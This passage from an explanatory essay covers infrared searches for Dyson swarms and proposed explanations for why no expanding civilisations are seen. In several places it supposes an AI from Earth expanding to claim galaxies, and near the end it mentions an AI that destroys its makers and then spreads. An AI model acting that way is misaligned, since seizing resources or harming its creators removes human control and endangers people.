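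Two of those four, D and E, were contaminated. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues observed them with the James Webb Space Telescope for the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026) and found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 per cent of the light attributed to it in the blurred images. A swarm at the predicted temperature would lie within 1 au of its star, so close that the telescope would have shown the two as a single point. The measurements that could isolate the stars' own light showed no significant excess. The archive check had missed the galaxies near D and E, so its failure to find one behind F or I is only weak evidence that none is there.

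The original search underestimated how often a background galaxy would line up with a star by chance. Any given star has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. Suazo and colleagues applied this figure only to the stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, but WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a background galaxy made them look bright. Applying the figure to all 5 million stars gives about 60 chance alignments. Other steps in the search would have caught many of these, but Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

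The project has therefore found no convincing swarm, but it searched only for swarms that have temperatures of 100 to 700 K and block at least a tenth of their star's light. A complete swarm could hide its star altogether, so a search that begins with a catalogue of visible stars would miss it. An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars estimated that, in the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 has a partial swarm, and the true number may well be zero.

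### What a cold search would add

Garrett points out that nearly all past searches could detect only waste heat at roughly 100 to 600 K. They would have missed the cold computers he describes, which would be at 5 to 30 K and radiate mainly at wavelengths of 0.1 to a few millimetres.

Three surveys, DEBRIS, DUNES and SONS, have already looked for cold dust around 446, 133 and 100 nearby stars. Garrett estimates that their data could reveal about 10²⁰ watts of waste heat around a nearby star, which is less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Project Hephaistos could detect waste heat only if it was at least about a tenth of the star's output. Present telescopes could detect even less than 10¹⁸ watts around Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Complete cold shells around stars like the Sun would be visible from thousands of light years away, and might already be in the Planck satellite's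 catalogues, labelled as something else.

Natural objects would again cause most of the false alarms, and Garrett proposes several tests to rule them out. Cold gas clouds emit at the particular wavelengths of molecules such as carbon monoxide, which a panel would not. Dust grains radiate less efficiently at longer wavelengths, but a large solid panel would radiate about equally well at all of them. A halo would also move across the sky with its star, unlike a distant galaxy.

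Garrett has not yet published results from such a search. Finding nothing would extend the evidence to nearly the whole range of temperatures at which a computer might release its heat, at least for nearby stars. It would provide little evidence about civilisations that are short of material and therefore keep their swarms warm.

### Why is nothing visible?

People could not have evolved on a planet that an expanding civilisation had already turned into computers, so Earth's survival is weak evidence about how common expansion is. The lack of visible expansion further away is stronger evidence, but fast expansion would be hard to detect before it reached us. If a civilisation starts at distance d and spreads at speed v, its light reaches us after d/c and its probes after d/v, and we can see it only between those two times. For a civilisation a billion light years away, that gap is a billion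 years if it spreads at half the speed of light, but only about 10 million years at 99 per cent.

Robin Hanson and colleagues built a model around this effect in 2021. They define "grabby" civilisations as those that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they take and prevent new civilisations from arising there. If evolution has to pass several very unlikely steps to produce intelligence, most intelligent life should appear long after today, on planets around long-lived stars, which makes humans look surprisingly early. The researchers explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so before then. In their model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The case is weaker if the unlikely steps were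 few or if small red stars cannot support complex life, because humans would then be less unusual.

Olson studies the same kind of expansion, and the same geometry applies to his fast expanders. If Olson and Hanson are right, an AI from Earth would have to share the reachable galaxies with other civilisations. Hanson's model gives each grabby civilisation between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at least 100 times fewer than the 4 billion in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. Delay would also matter more, because neighbours would take any galaxies the AI had not yet claimed. But with a boundary hundreds of millions of light years away, a one-year delay would still lose only about a hundred-millionth of the total, or less.

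Intelligence may instead be so rare that nobody else is within sight. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses for quantities such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Some of these quantities are uncertain by dozens of powers of ten. Once the calculation includes the full range of uncertainty, the average number of civilisations can be large even though there is a good chance of none. They put the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent. If we are alone, an AI from Earth would have no competitors, and we could learn nothing from the silence about what advanced AIs want, because there would be no others to judge by.

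Perhaps civilisations are common but choose not to expand, although a single exception would be enough to fill a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg list groups that might expand anyway, including enthusiasts for space travel, religious movements and people fleeing their rulers. A government might even expand to stop such groups from escaping. If launching probes takes as little energy as the 30-gram calculation implies, every group in every civilisation would have to hold back for this explanation to hold. If it takes most of a star's output for thousands of years, a majority could prevent it, which makes the explanation more plausible. If correct, the explanation would be mild evidence that AIs elsewhere did not aim to expand either, but an AI built on Earth might have quite different goals.

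An old civilisation could also be present and hiding, perhaps while it waits for a colder universe. Armstrong and Sandberg note that probes could spread quietly and enforce a ban on further expansion. A single early civilisation could do this, even if others disagreed. If one had, an expanding AI from Earth would meet resistance as soon as it broke the ban. Sandberg and colleagues point out that some plans would be impossible to hide. A civilisation that wanted to gather as much matter as possible in one place could bring home about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster before cosmic expansion prevented it, but it would have to turn a large part of whole galaxies into radiation, and nobody has seen anything like that.

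Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in 2009 that fast growth may be unsustainable, so that civilisations either slow down or collapse. Earth's heat limit is one possible cause. Slow growth doesn't fully explain why we see no expanding civilisations, because even modest ships could settle the Milky Way in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. For collapse to explain it, almost every civilisation would have to collapse before launching its first probes. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a civilisation could launch probes within a few decades of developing dangerous technology, which leaves little time for disaster. AI is a poor candidate for the disaster, since an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would be just as visible as they would have been.

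A physical barrier would affect every civilisation equally, whatever it wanted. Dust between the galaxies might be thicker than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, or machines might not survive millions of years in space. Either of these would confine an AI to its own star or galaxy, but it could still build a swarm there, and searches of nearby stars might still find swarms built by others. If no machine can fully copy itself from raw rock, it may be impossible to build swarms at all, and an AI from Earth would have to depend on factories on Earth.
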